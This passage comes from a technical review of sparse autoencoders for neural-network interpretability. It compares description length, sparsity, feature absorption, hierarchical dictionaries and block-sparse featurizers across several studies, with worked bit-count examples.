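| Wide, few latents active | positions | almost whole digits, similar to images in the dataset |

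The number of bits grew in proportion to L0 in the narrow dictionaries. The wide ones had a small L0, but specifying which latents were active took more and more bits. The shortest description used strokes, which are also the parts a person would probably choose.

Bricken and colleagues had found a turning point only in artificial data, so a minimum in real data is an advance. Measuring the error on test images also makes memorization harder, because a stored training digit rarely matches a new one exactly. But these SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment is not evidence that a network uses strokes. People write digits in strokes, so a method that finds regularities in the images should be able to find strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also judged the latents by eye, on one dataset and at one tolerance.

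Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length started to rise at about the dictionary width where the number of dead latents, which never become active, also started to rise. Sharkey and colleagues had looked for dead latents as a sign of an oversized dictionary in 2022. Counting dead latents would be much easier than counting bits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test the link systematically, and the number of dead latents depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but with countermeasures only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents.

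### The missing test in language models

No published study seems to have repeated the digit experiment on a language model, which would mean training SAEs of many widths to the same error on the model's activations and counting the bits. The GPT-2 figures compare one SAE with two extremes, so they don't show whether 10,000 or 100,000 latents would have given a shorter code.

Later work has come close. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, counted bits for the vision model DINOv3, but to find the best number of directions to group together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, adopt the view of an SAE as a message, but they measure its length by L0 alone and assume that the receiver already has the decoder. By that measure, widening the dictionary adds nothing to the message's length, so the dictionary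 cannot have a best width.

For their main result, they assume that each activation is a sum of known concept directions. They prove under simplifying conditions that if the most accurate SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with unmixed latents needs more active latents to match its accuracy. The difference can be larger when concepts occur together more often. A sparse and accurate code can therefore consist of parts that each mix several concepts, even though its decoder is linear.

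*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports a smooth trade-off between L0 and accuracy as the sparsity penalty varies, with no "bump" or "knee" to pick out one setting. The paper treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. But the curves don't measure description length, which can still have a minimum over dictionary size even if error changes smoothly with L0.

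Scaling laws give a rough idea of where that minimum might be. These are formulas, fitted to many trained SAEs, that predict the error from the dictionary size and the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from GPT-4, using a method that keeps exactly $k$ latents active on every token. Their fitted law, with $D$ for the dictionary size, is

$$L(D,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln D - 0.042\ln k \ln D} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

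The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the error that remains at a given $k$ however wide the dictionary becomes.

Gao and colleagues did not count bits, but one can use their law to find how far $k$ could fall at each doubling without raising the error. Starting from about a million latents with 32 active, doubling the dictionary lets $k$ fall to about 25. That is a drop of 22%, when 3.6% would be enough to shorten the code. Continuing to the size of their largest SAE, with 7 bits per strength, gives these estimates:

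| Dictionary size | Active latents at equal error | Bits per token, by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million ($2^{20}$) | 32 | 864 |
| 2 million ($2^{21}$) | 25.1 | 702 |
| 4 million ($2^{22}$) | 20.3 | 588 |
| 16 million ($2^{24}$) | 14.2 | 441 |

The code keeps getting shorter as the dictionary grows. The estimates use rounded coefficients and assume that 7 bits are enough at every size, but the margin is wide. If the law is right, the best dictionary for these activations either has more than 16 million latents or depends on how many bits it takes to send the dictionary itself. Gao and colleagues' other quality measures, such as how well single latents predict known properties of the text, also generally improved with dictionary size, so they don't indicate a best size either.

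Other scaling studies suggest that the answer would vary from case to case. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits a similar law to embeddings of scientific abstracts, where one vector represents a whole text, and finds that doubling the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents lowers the error by 8 to 12%. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 public SAEs to fit a separate law to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 language models. Extra width reduced the error more slowly in the middle and final layers than elsewhere. The saving in L0 from a wider dictionary probably differs between layers too, so the shortest code might need a different width at each. Zaher and colleagues caution that the wider SAEs had different training budgets, which affects the comparison.

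Differences in training could badly distort a bit count. *Circuits Updates*, a collection of notes from Anthropic dated April 2024, mentions cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. By the bound, a change like that would shorten the GPT-2 code from 1,405 bits to about 940. The exchange rate between active latents and dictionary size depends on a difference of 4.4% in L0, so anyone looking for the shortest code would have to train every SAE equally well.

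In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue, without counting bits, that L0 has a correct value for a given SAE and set of training data. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and if it is too high, the SAE finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. Their proposed measure finds the correct value in toy models, and in language models it agrees with the L0 at which small sets of latents best predict known properties of the text. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. The bit counts estimated from the scaling law favour even fewer, with a wider dictionary to keep the error down. If both results hold for the same network, its shortest code could have latents that mix features.

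## When a combination or a subtype deserves its own feature

Many of the latents a wider dictionary adds stand for things the narrower one could already express, such as a combination ("blue square") or a subtype ("comma"). Ayonrinde and colleagues use two small models, one for combinations and one for subtypes, to work out when adding such latents saves bits. In both models a feature is either on or off, so the description doesn't need to include its strength.

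### Two features that sometimes occur together

Suppose an activation contains a direction $\mathbf{v}_A$, a direction $\mathbf{v}_B$, both or neither. One dictionary has two latents, A and B, which are both active when both directions are present. Another has three latents, "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. The "both" latent has the direction $\mathbf{v}_A + \mathbf{v}_B$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so they differ only in code length.

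Let $p_A$ be the fraction of inputs that contain feature A, $p_B$ the fraction that contain feature B, and $q$ the fraction that contain both. Let $H(p)$ be the number of bits per input needed to record whether a latent is on, if it is on with probability $p$.

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | $p_A + p_B$ | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ |
| A only, B only, both | $p_A + p_B - q$ | $H(p_A - q) + H(p_B - q) + H(q)$ |

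The three-latent dictionary has the lower L0 whenever the features ever occur together, so an analyst who minimizes L0 will always choose it. The number of bits can go either way. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the results are:

| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
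| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Using two latents still takes 0.938 bits, because the sender records each one separately and saves no bits when they occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that the combination deserves its own latent when A and B are strongly correlated, but not when they are weakly correlated. For features this common, the break-even correlation is about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always occur together.

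The threshold is much lower for rare features. If A and B are each present on 1% of inputs, they would occur together on 0.01% by chance, and the third latent starts to shorten the description when they occur together on 0.027%, a correlation of only 0.017. As features become rarer, the threshold approaches $e \approx 2.7$ times the chance rate. Many latents in a language model's SAE are active on far fewer than 1% of tokens, and features that belong to the same subject probably coincide much more often than three times chance. The rule therefore permits a lot of splitting in language. The extra direction must also be sent, but this does little to prevent splitting. For an activation of 768 numbers at 7 bits each, the direction takes 5,376 bits, which the saving in the 5% case offsets after about 68,000 tokens.

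The rule also gives an awkward result for Leask and colleagues' blue square example, where the natural dictionary has one latent for each of three colours and each of three shapes. Suppose every input shows one object and all nine combinations are equally common. Each of the six latents is then on a third of the time, and recording them separately takes $6 \times 0.918 = 5.51$ bits. With one latent per combination, each is on a ninth of the time, and recording them takes $9 \times 0.503 = 4.53$ bits. The nine-latent dictionary therefore uses fewer bits and has a lower L0, even though colour and shape are independent.

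The six latents give a longer description because an object that is blue cannot also be red, and a sender who records each colour separately can't use that fact. A sender who transmits the colour as one choice among three, and then the shape in the same way, needs only 3.17 bits.

### A subtype inside a broader feature

Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature never appears without "animal". Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. There are at least three ways to encode this:

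| Latents | How the sender records them | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, bird | separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| other animal, bird | separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| animal, then bird | bird only if animal is on | 0.15 | 0.569 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the last two and call the last one a tree. They argue that a tree still satisfies independent additivity, because each subtype has a single path to the root and a person can understand the whole tree as one unit.

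Their claim that the tree always takes fewer bits follows from the chain rule of entropy, by which the cost of two facts is the cost of the first plus the cost of the second once the first is known:

$$H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B \mid A) = H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B\mid A}).$$

Here $p_{B \mid A}$ is the fraction of animals that are birds. The second term has the factor $p_A$ because the receiver already knows there is no bird when there is no animal. The exclusive latents carry the same information, since anyone who knows which of them is on knows whether there is an animal and whether it is a bird. But a sender who records them separately pays more than the joint entropy. The excess is their mutual information, the number of bits that one latent reveals about the other:

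$$H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) - H(A,B) = I(\text{other animal};\ \text{bird}).$$

Two latents that are each sometimes on, but never together, cannot be independent, so this quantity is always positive.

The saving is also tiny, at 0.004 bits out of 0.573 in the example. For rare features it is roughly $1.44\,(p_A - p_B)\,p_B$, so if both features become ten times rarer, the saving becomes about a hundred times smaller. The bits needed to encode strengths can easily outweigh it. If "bird" needs its own 7-bit strength in addition to the strength of "animal", the tree takes another 0.35 bits per input. The exclusive latents need only one strength, provided the animal and bird parts of the activation stay in a fixed ratio.

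The paper's expression for the tree's L0, $p_A + p_{B\mid A}$, contains a slip. It would give 0.6 here, although "animal" is on for 10% of inputs and "bird" for 5%. The conditional probability has to be multiplied by $p_A$:

$$L_0 = p_A + p_A\,p_{B \mid A} = p_A + p_B = 0.15.$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues' conclusion holds after the correction. The tree still has a higher L0 than the exclusive latents, so minimizing L0 would never select it.

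With several subtypes, the tree can also take more bits than separate latents. Suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks: 5% commas, 4% periods and 1% question marks. Three exclusive latents with no parent take 0.609 bits per token. A tree that first sends "punctuation" and then records each of the three subtypes separately takes 0.713, because it encodes the subtypes as if they were independent when only one can occur at a time. If the sender instead transmits the subtype as a single choice among three, the tree takes 0.605. Whether "punctuation" should be a feature above "comma" therefore depends on which of these two codes the analyst allows.

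### What a joint coder would pay

The choice of code matters for more than trees. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not consider how many bits a sender would need with each of their two dictionaries if the sender could exploit any dependence between latents, but the answer follows directly from their model. Such a sender gives each possible combination of latents its own codeword.

For A and B there are four possible situations: neither, A only, B only and both. The two-latent dictionary represents them with four different patterns of active latents, and so does the three-latent dictionary. The patterns have different names, but their probabilities are the same. The joint entropy must therefore be the same too:

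| A and B | Joint coder, either dictionary | Two latents recorded separately | Three latents recorded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| together on 5% of inputs | 0.848 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If the latents are coded jointly, the dictionaries with and without a latent for "A and B" need the same number of bits, apart from those used once to describe the dictionary itself. Whether "A and B" counts as a feature therefore depends entirely on the requirement to code the latents separately. When A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, separate coding adds 0.090 bits to the two-latent code and 0.012 bits to the three-latent code. The added bits measure how far the latents are from being statistically independent. Among dictionaries that carry the same information, the one whose latents are closest to independent has the shortest separate code.

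The same holds for the other examples. Joint coding takes 0.569 bits for animals and birds with any of the three sets of latents, and 3.17 bits for coloured shapes with either six or nine latents.

A defender of the criterion can accept all this and still say that separate coding is the right standard, because people interpret latents one at a time. On this view, the extra bits measure the information lost by reading each latent without knowing how it relates to the others. If two latents almost always appear together, someone who studies them separately will miss that, and separate coding uses extra bits because it ignores the same relationship.

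This is a good reason to prefer separate coding, but the number of bits is a poor measure of how easily a person can understand a latent. The shorter code in the 5% case contains a latent for "A without B". Explaining it requires mentioning B, and anyone who wants to know whether A is present has to check two latents. The original A and B are easier to understand separately, but $H(p)$ doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how often a latent is on. Trees are already an exception to strictly separate coding. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow them because people find them natural, and one could argue for "one of three colours" on the same grounds. How much structure a reader can handle is a question about people, and the answer can change which coding is preferable.

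### How sparsity distorts nested features

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how the sparsity penalty affects nested features. They made artificial activations from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

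Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features appear only with the common one, keeping the rare feature's frequency at 5%. The common feature's latent switched off whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent came to represent the sum of the two features' directions. They call this feature absorption. Training had produced the same kind of dictionary as the one with "bird" and "other animal".

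They also prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On an input that contains both features, the broad latent has strength $1-\delta$. The narrow latent has strength 1 and supplies the missing share $\delta$ of the broad direction. The reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, but the strengths add up to $2-\delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, however rarely the features occur together.

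Description length also favours absorption, unless the code allows trees. With the frequencies in that experiment, the two correct latents take 1.098 bits if the sender records them separately, the absorbed pair takes 1.008, and a tree takes 0.992.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network, Gemma-2-2B, using the first letter of a word as a test feature. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to find the direction for each letter. In one SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, a latent for words beginning with S worked well overall but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the probe's about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the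 "S" direction.

They then removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent harmed the network's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other. If they deleted the probe's direction from that latent before removing it, the removal had no significant effect. The network was using the information that "short" begins with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this fact was off.

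Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates. However, the evidence from real networks concerns only spelling, and the measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the network has moved the first-letter information to another token.

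A milder form appears when the broad feature's strength varies. In one artificial example, both features were present at strength 1, but the broad latent's activation was only 0.22. When the broad feature's strength fell to 0.75, the broad latent switched off. It had become a correction to the narrow latent, and its activation no longer showed how much of the broad feature was present. The SAE still passed the formal test of independent additivity because its decoder was linear, but an analyst could not interpret the broad latent without looking at the narrow one.

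*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to objectives that assess sparsity one sample at a time and don't encourage consistent use of a latent across samples. Description length depends on how often each latent is on across a whole dataset, but the comparison of 1.098 and 1.008 bits shows that this isn't enough to make a broad latent stay on for all its subtypes.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, examine the opposite substitution, in which one broad latent replaces several subtypes, although they call this absorption too. In their model, $k$ subtypes are present at once. Each has the same shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Coding every subtype gives no error and a penalty of $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction gives an error of $\alpha^2 k$ and a penalty of $\lambda$. The broad latent is at least as cheap when

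$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two subtypes and 1.11 for ten. With a single subtype there is no threshold, so a lone bird always keeps its own latent under this objective. An exact comparison of losses agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on 16 of these settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12. Their evidence from a real network, Pythia-160m, is less direct and consists of correlations in the arrangement of the SAE's directions for word families. The formula trades squared error against L0 at a rate set by $\lambda$, so it gives a threshold for a penalty rather than for bits.

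### Too few active latents

Sparsity can also distort features that aren't nested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When they reversed the correlation, the added component became negative. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might likewise contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

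In a larger version with 50 features, 11 were present on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Anyone who compared the two by error at equal L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary. SAEs that started with too few active latents did not fully recover when the limit was later set to 11, but those that started with too many did.

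For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They take a sharp rise in the overlap between the latents' directions as a sign that L0 is too low. However, the overlap curves for some layers are quite flat, and they recommend using the method to rule out bad values of L0 rather than to find an exact one.

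They also object that description length cannot choose an L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error. This is largely right about Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, since at a fixed width the tolerance mostly determines how many latents must be active. The artificial data show that a loose tolerance can make description length select mixed features. If the tolerance is close to zero, an SAE needs about 11 active latents to meet it, and description length can select the correct dictionary. The mixed dictionary meets a tolerance of 2.73 with 5 active latents, while the correct one needs more. Both have 50 latents, so by the bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ the mixed dictionary has the shorter code.

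### Dictionaries that keep the parent

One response is to change the training so that broad latents survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must rebuild the activation as well as they can without help, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

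$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \ldots\}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. (There is also a small auxiliary term.) An early latent for "animal" can't leave birds to a later latent, because the smallest dictionary has to represent birds without it.

On artificial data in which features formed a tree, a standard SAE switched off the parent latents when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them on. Bussmann and colleagues then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest of the five nested dictionaries had 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

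| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAE also did better on tests of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact.

Bussmann and colleagues do not report description length, but the simple bound gives a rough estimate. Both SAEs have the same width and L0, so with 7-bit strengths both need at most $40 \times (7 + 16) = 920$ bits per token. The standard SAE has the smaller error, so it would probably need fewer bits at equal error. By this count, it gives the better description even though it has ten times as much absorption. A code that uses the relations between broad and narrow latents might change the result.

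Other designs build hierarchy into how latents activate. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, and tests it on the same kind of artificial data as the Matryoshka SAE. The design in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the tree that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed. It assigns each narrow latent to a parent and sets the latent's strength to zero whenever the parent is off. During training, it also moves unused latents to parents that would benefit from more children. In the paper's comparison at an L0 of 80, this SAE matched or beat standard and Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption.

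Cao and colleagues also show that a parent latent can be active whenever its child is active without the two being related in meaning. One latent in their SAE, which had no meaning they could identify, was active on 20% of tokens, including every token that activated any of many unrelated latents. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore require the directions of both parent and child to align with the concept that the child represents.

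A tree code has no such safeguard. A latent that is on for 0.1% of tokens takes 0.0114 bits per token to record separately. The same latent takes only 0.0091 bits under a meaningless parent that is on for 20% of tokens, including every token where the latent is on. Grouping two unrelated latents therefore saves a fifth of the bits, so even the shortest tree could misrepresent which features are subtypes of which.

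None of these studies of absorption, L0 or hierarchical SAEs appears to have measured description length. They evaluate SAEs by reconstruction error, absorption, probing and similar tests. It is therefore still unknown whether a tree-structured SAE gives a shorter code for a language model's activations. The comparison would require little more than SAEs trained to the same error and a measurement of each child's entropy when its parent is on.

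## Whether the shortest code uses single directions or multi-dimensional blocks

A bird or a comma is either present or absent, but a network also represents concepts that vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve in an image or the year a text refers to. The activations for such a concept often lie along a curved surface with few dimensions, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can describe this manifold only with single directions.

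### One surface, many latents

Suppose the activations for a concept lie on a circle of radius 1, and the angle gives the orientation of a curve. Two coordinates describe every point exactly. An SAE with only one active latent per point has to cut the circle into slices and give each slice its own direction. With $n$ slices, the average squared error is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$. The error is about 19% with four slices and 1% with 18. Cutting a two-dimensional surface equally finely takes hundreds of pieces.

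Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered it. Latents spent this way are unavailable for rarer features. To estimate the damage, they treat training as a problem of dividing $D$ latents among features:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = D .$$

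Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it gets $n_i$ latents. Both are assumed to follow power laws, with $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L_i(n_i) \propto n_i^{-\beta}$. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $D$ if $\beta > \alpha$, but only as $D^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta < \alpha$, because common surfaces then keep absorbing latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary finds only about 62% more features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a surface and all the others were simple on/off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million of the on/off features.

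Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. The slow decline with $\beta \approx 0.05$ comes from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength. When strength also varied, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against their worry. The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. They infer 0.5 to 0.7 from public SAEs in which a latent's frequency falls with its rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the range their model covers.

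*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved surfaces for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along a surface, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the network uses position on the surface.

They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a surface. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the surface and is active everywhere on it. In shattering, different latents cover different regions, with little overlap. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover the surface and no small group is enough. On average, all five types of SAE they trained showed dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about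 the decade.

### Switching on a whole block

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the company Goodfire, change the unit that an SAE switches on. Their block-sparse featurizers replace each single direction with a block of $b$ directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{g \in S} \mathbf{z}_g \mathbf{D}_g .$$

Here $S$ is the support, the set of active blocks. $\mathbf{D}_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $\mathbf{z}_g$ contains its $b$ coordinates, which may be negative. The encoder calculates coordinates for all $G$ blocks, keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Only the number of active blocks is limited, so an active block may use all its coordinates. With $b = 1$, the method reduces to an SAE with signed strengths.

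The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept. An analyst can rotate the axes inside a block without changing the reconstruction, so no single coordinate has meaning on its own. A person therefore has to read a block's coordinates together, and Ayonrinde and colleagues' requirement of independent additivity in effect applies to blocks instead of latents.

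Fel and colleagues built three versions. The "vanilla" version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The "Grassmannian" version uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within a block at right angles to each other. The "Group Lasso" version selects blocks with a penalty on their lengths instead of a fixed $k$.

One test of whether blocks recover known surfaces used artificial activations made from 128 factors in 128 dimensions, with four factors present at a time. Half of the factors were single directions and half were curved surfaces such as circles, spheres and helices. The score for each factor was the share of the variance in its contribution that the best-matching block explained. The three versions of the block method averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents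 active, scored 0.53, even though the test allowed it as many latents per factor as the factor's subspace has dimensions.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) states that the method relies on the assumption that each activation is a sum of contributions from a few concepts, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. The artificial activations were ideal for blocks because they satisfy this assumption by construction.

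### The four parts of the message

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error cannot determine $b$. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to send an activation to within an allowed distortion $\delta$:

$$L_\delta(\mathbf{x}) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\mathbf{z}) + L_\delta(\mathbf{r}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary}) .$$

The residual $\mathbf{r}$ is the part of the activation that the active blocks do not reconstruct, and $N$ is the number of activations that share the dictionary.

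| Part | What the sender transmits | As $b$ grows, with $G$ and $k$ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active | stays the same |
| Code | the coordinates in the active blocks | grows |
| Residual | the remaining error, down to $\delta$ | shrinks |
| Dictionary | the subspace of each block, sent once | grows almost in proportion to $b$ |

A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the allowed variance, and none if its variance is below $\delta$. The same formula applies to the residual along each of its axes. A coordinate with variance $16\delta$ takes 2 bits. If 16 blocks are active, adding a dimension with that variance to each one adds 32 bits to the code, so the extra dimensions are worthwhile only if they shorten the residual's code by more than 32 bits.

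The dictionary takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits per free parameter, where $N$ is the number of activations, much like the rounding rule that Ramírez and Sapiro used for images. For activations with 768 numbers, 8,192 blocks of three directions have about 18.8 million free parameters. Encoding these parameters adds 187 bits per activation when the dictionary is shared among a million activations, but only 2.5 bits when it is shared among 100 million.

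The support is where grouping has its clearest advantage. Suppose a sender wants to use 48 coordinates. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks of three takes

$$\log_2\binom{8192}{16} \approx 164 \text{ bits},$$

while choosing 48 of the same 24,576 directions separately takes

$$\log_2\binom{24576}{48} \approx 497 \text{ bits}.$$

Single directions and blocks both require sending 48 coordinates. The block code saves 333 bits because one label selects three directions, but this code cannot select any other combination of them.

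### The minimum for DINOv3

To set $\delta$, Fel and colleagues tested how accurate the activations of the vision model DINOv3 need to be for ordinary tasks. They trained simple linear classifiers and depth predictors on the exact activations, then kept them fixed while rounding the activations more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) hardly fell until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the variance in the originals. For depth estimation to keep 95% of its accuracy, they had to explain about 90%. Fel and colleagues therefore allowed distortions of 20% and 10%, and also calculated the number of bits needed at 5% and 1%.

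A tolerance based on use is easier to defend than a round number. The test may still be too lenient for a featurizer, because rounding spreads small errors over all the numbers in an activation, while a featurizer can drop a rare concept completely and lose little variance.

The 96 trained configurations of each version used blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions, dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. At 20% distortion, the Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The best block dimension fell as the dictionary grew, probably because a larger dictionary can cover one surface with several small blocks.

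The block size $b$ that gives the shortest code depends on the version of the featurizer. For the vanilla version it was between one and three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes as good as anything else. Group Lasso did best with larger blocks. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of $b$.

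The result also depends on the formula used to count bits. The smooth expression $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ replaced the cut-off at $\delta$ to make the best $b$ steadier, but it also assigns bits to error that the tolerance permits. A residual with variance exactly $\delta$ in all 768 directions takes no bits under the cut-off but 384 under the smooth formula. Halving that variance then saves 159 bits, about as many as the support takes for 16 blocks. This favours larger blocks. The smooth formula also assigns more bits to weak coordinates than the cut-off does, which favours smaller blocks, so its net effect is hard to predict.

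Fel and colleagues then asked how many of its dimensions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, compares the total variation in a block's coordinates with the variation along its strongest axis. It is 1 if the block uses one direction and $b$ if it uses all of them equally. The average levelled off near 3 even for blocks with 16 dimensions, so they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are on average roughly three-dimensional.

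The effective rank, another of their measures, is based on the entropy of the variances and gives more weight to weak axes. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, it was about 60 to 66% of the available dimensions at $b = 16$, or around ten. A typical large block therefore has a few strong dimensions and several weaker ones, and whether to call it three-dimensional depends on how much weight the weaker ones get.

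Curves in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, show another reason why the number is ambiguous. Researchers had already found neurons that each respond to curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents that divide the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that stayed active at every orientation and represented the whole range.

As the orientation went through a full turn, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. This loop can be split into harmonics, circular motions that go round once, twice, three times and so on, each in its own plane. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. When the block was instead given a pure circle plus an equal amount of noise, the second and third harmonics accounted for only 0.04% each, so noise cannot explain the 18% and 12%.

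Orientation is a single angle, so the surface has one dimension. But three harmonics need three planes, or six dimensions of activation space. The $b$ in a block-sparse featurizer counts the dimensions a surface spans, which can far exceed the number of ways the concept varies. With blocks of three, the best size for the Grassmannian version on DINOv3, the featurizer would have to split these harmonics among several blocks.

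### From a shorter code to a multi-dimensional concept

The main comparison uses the same $G$ and $k$ for blocks and single directions, so blocks of three have three times as many directions and send three times as many coordinates. The support takes the same number of bits for both, so the 333-bit saving does not apply. The blocks have the shorter description because their extra coordinates remove more bits from the residual than they add to the code and the dictionary.

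A fairer test of grouping would match the total number of directions and coordinates, for example by comparing 16 active four-dimensional blocks out of 8,192 with 64 active single directions out of 32,768. Both settings are in Fel and colleagues' grid. Specifying which blocks are active takes 164 bits, while specifying which single directions are active takes 664, so the code with single directions would have to save more than 500 bits elsewhere to be shorter. It might save some because single directions can combine freely, but blocks could well give the shorter code here too.

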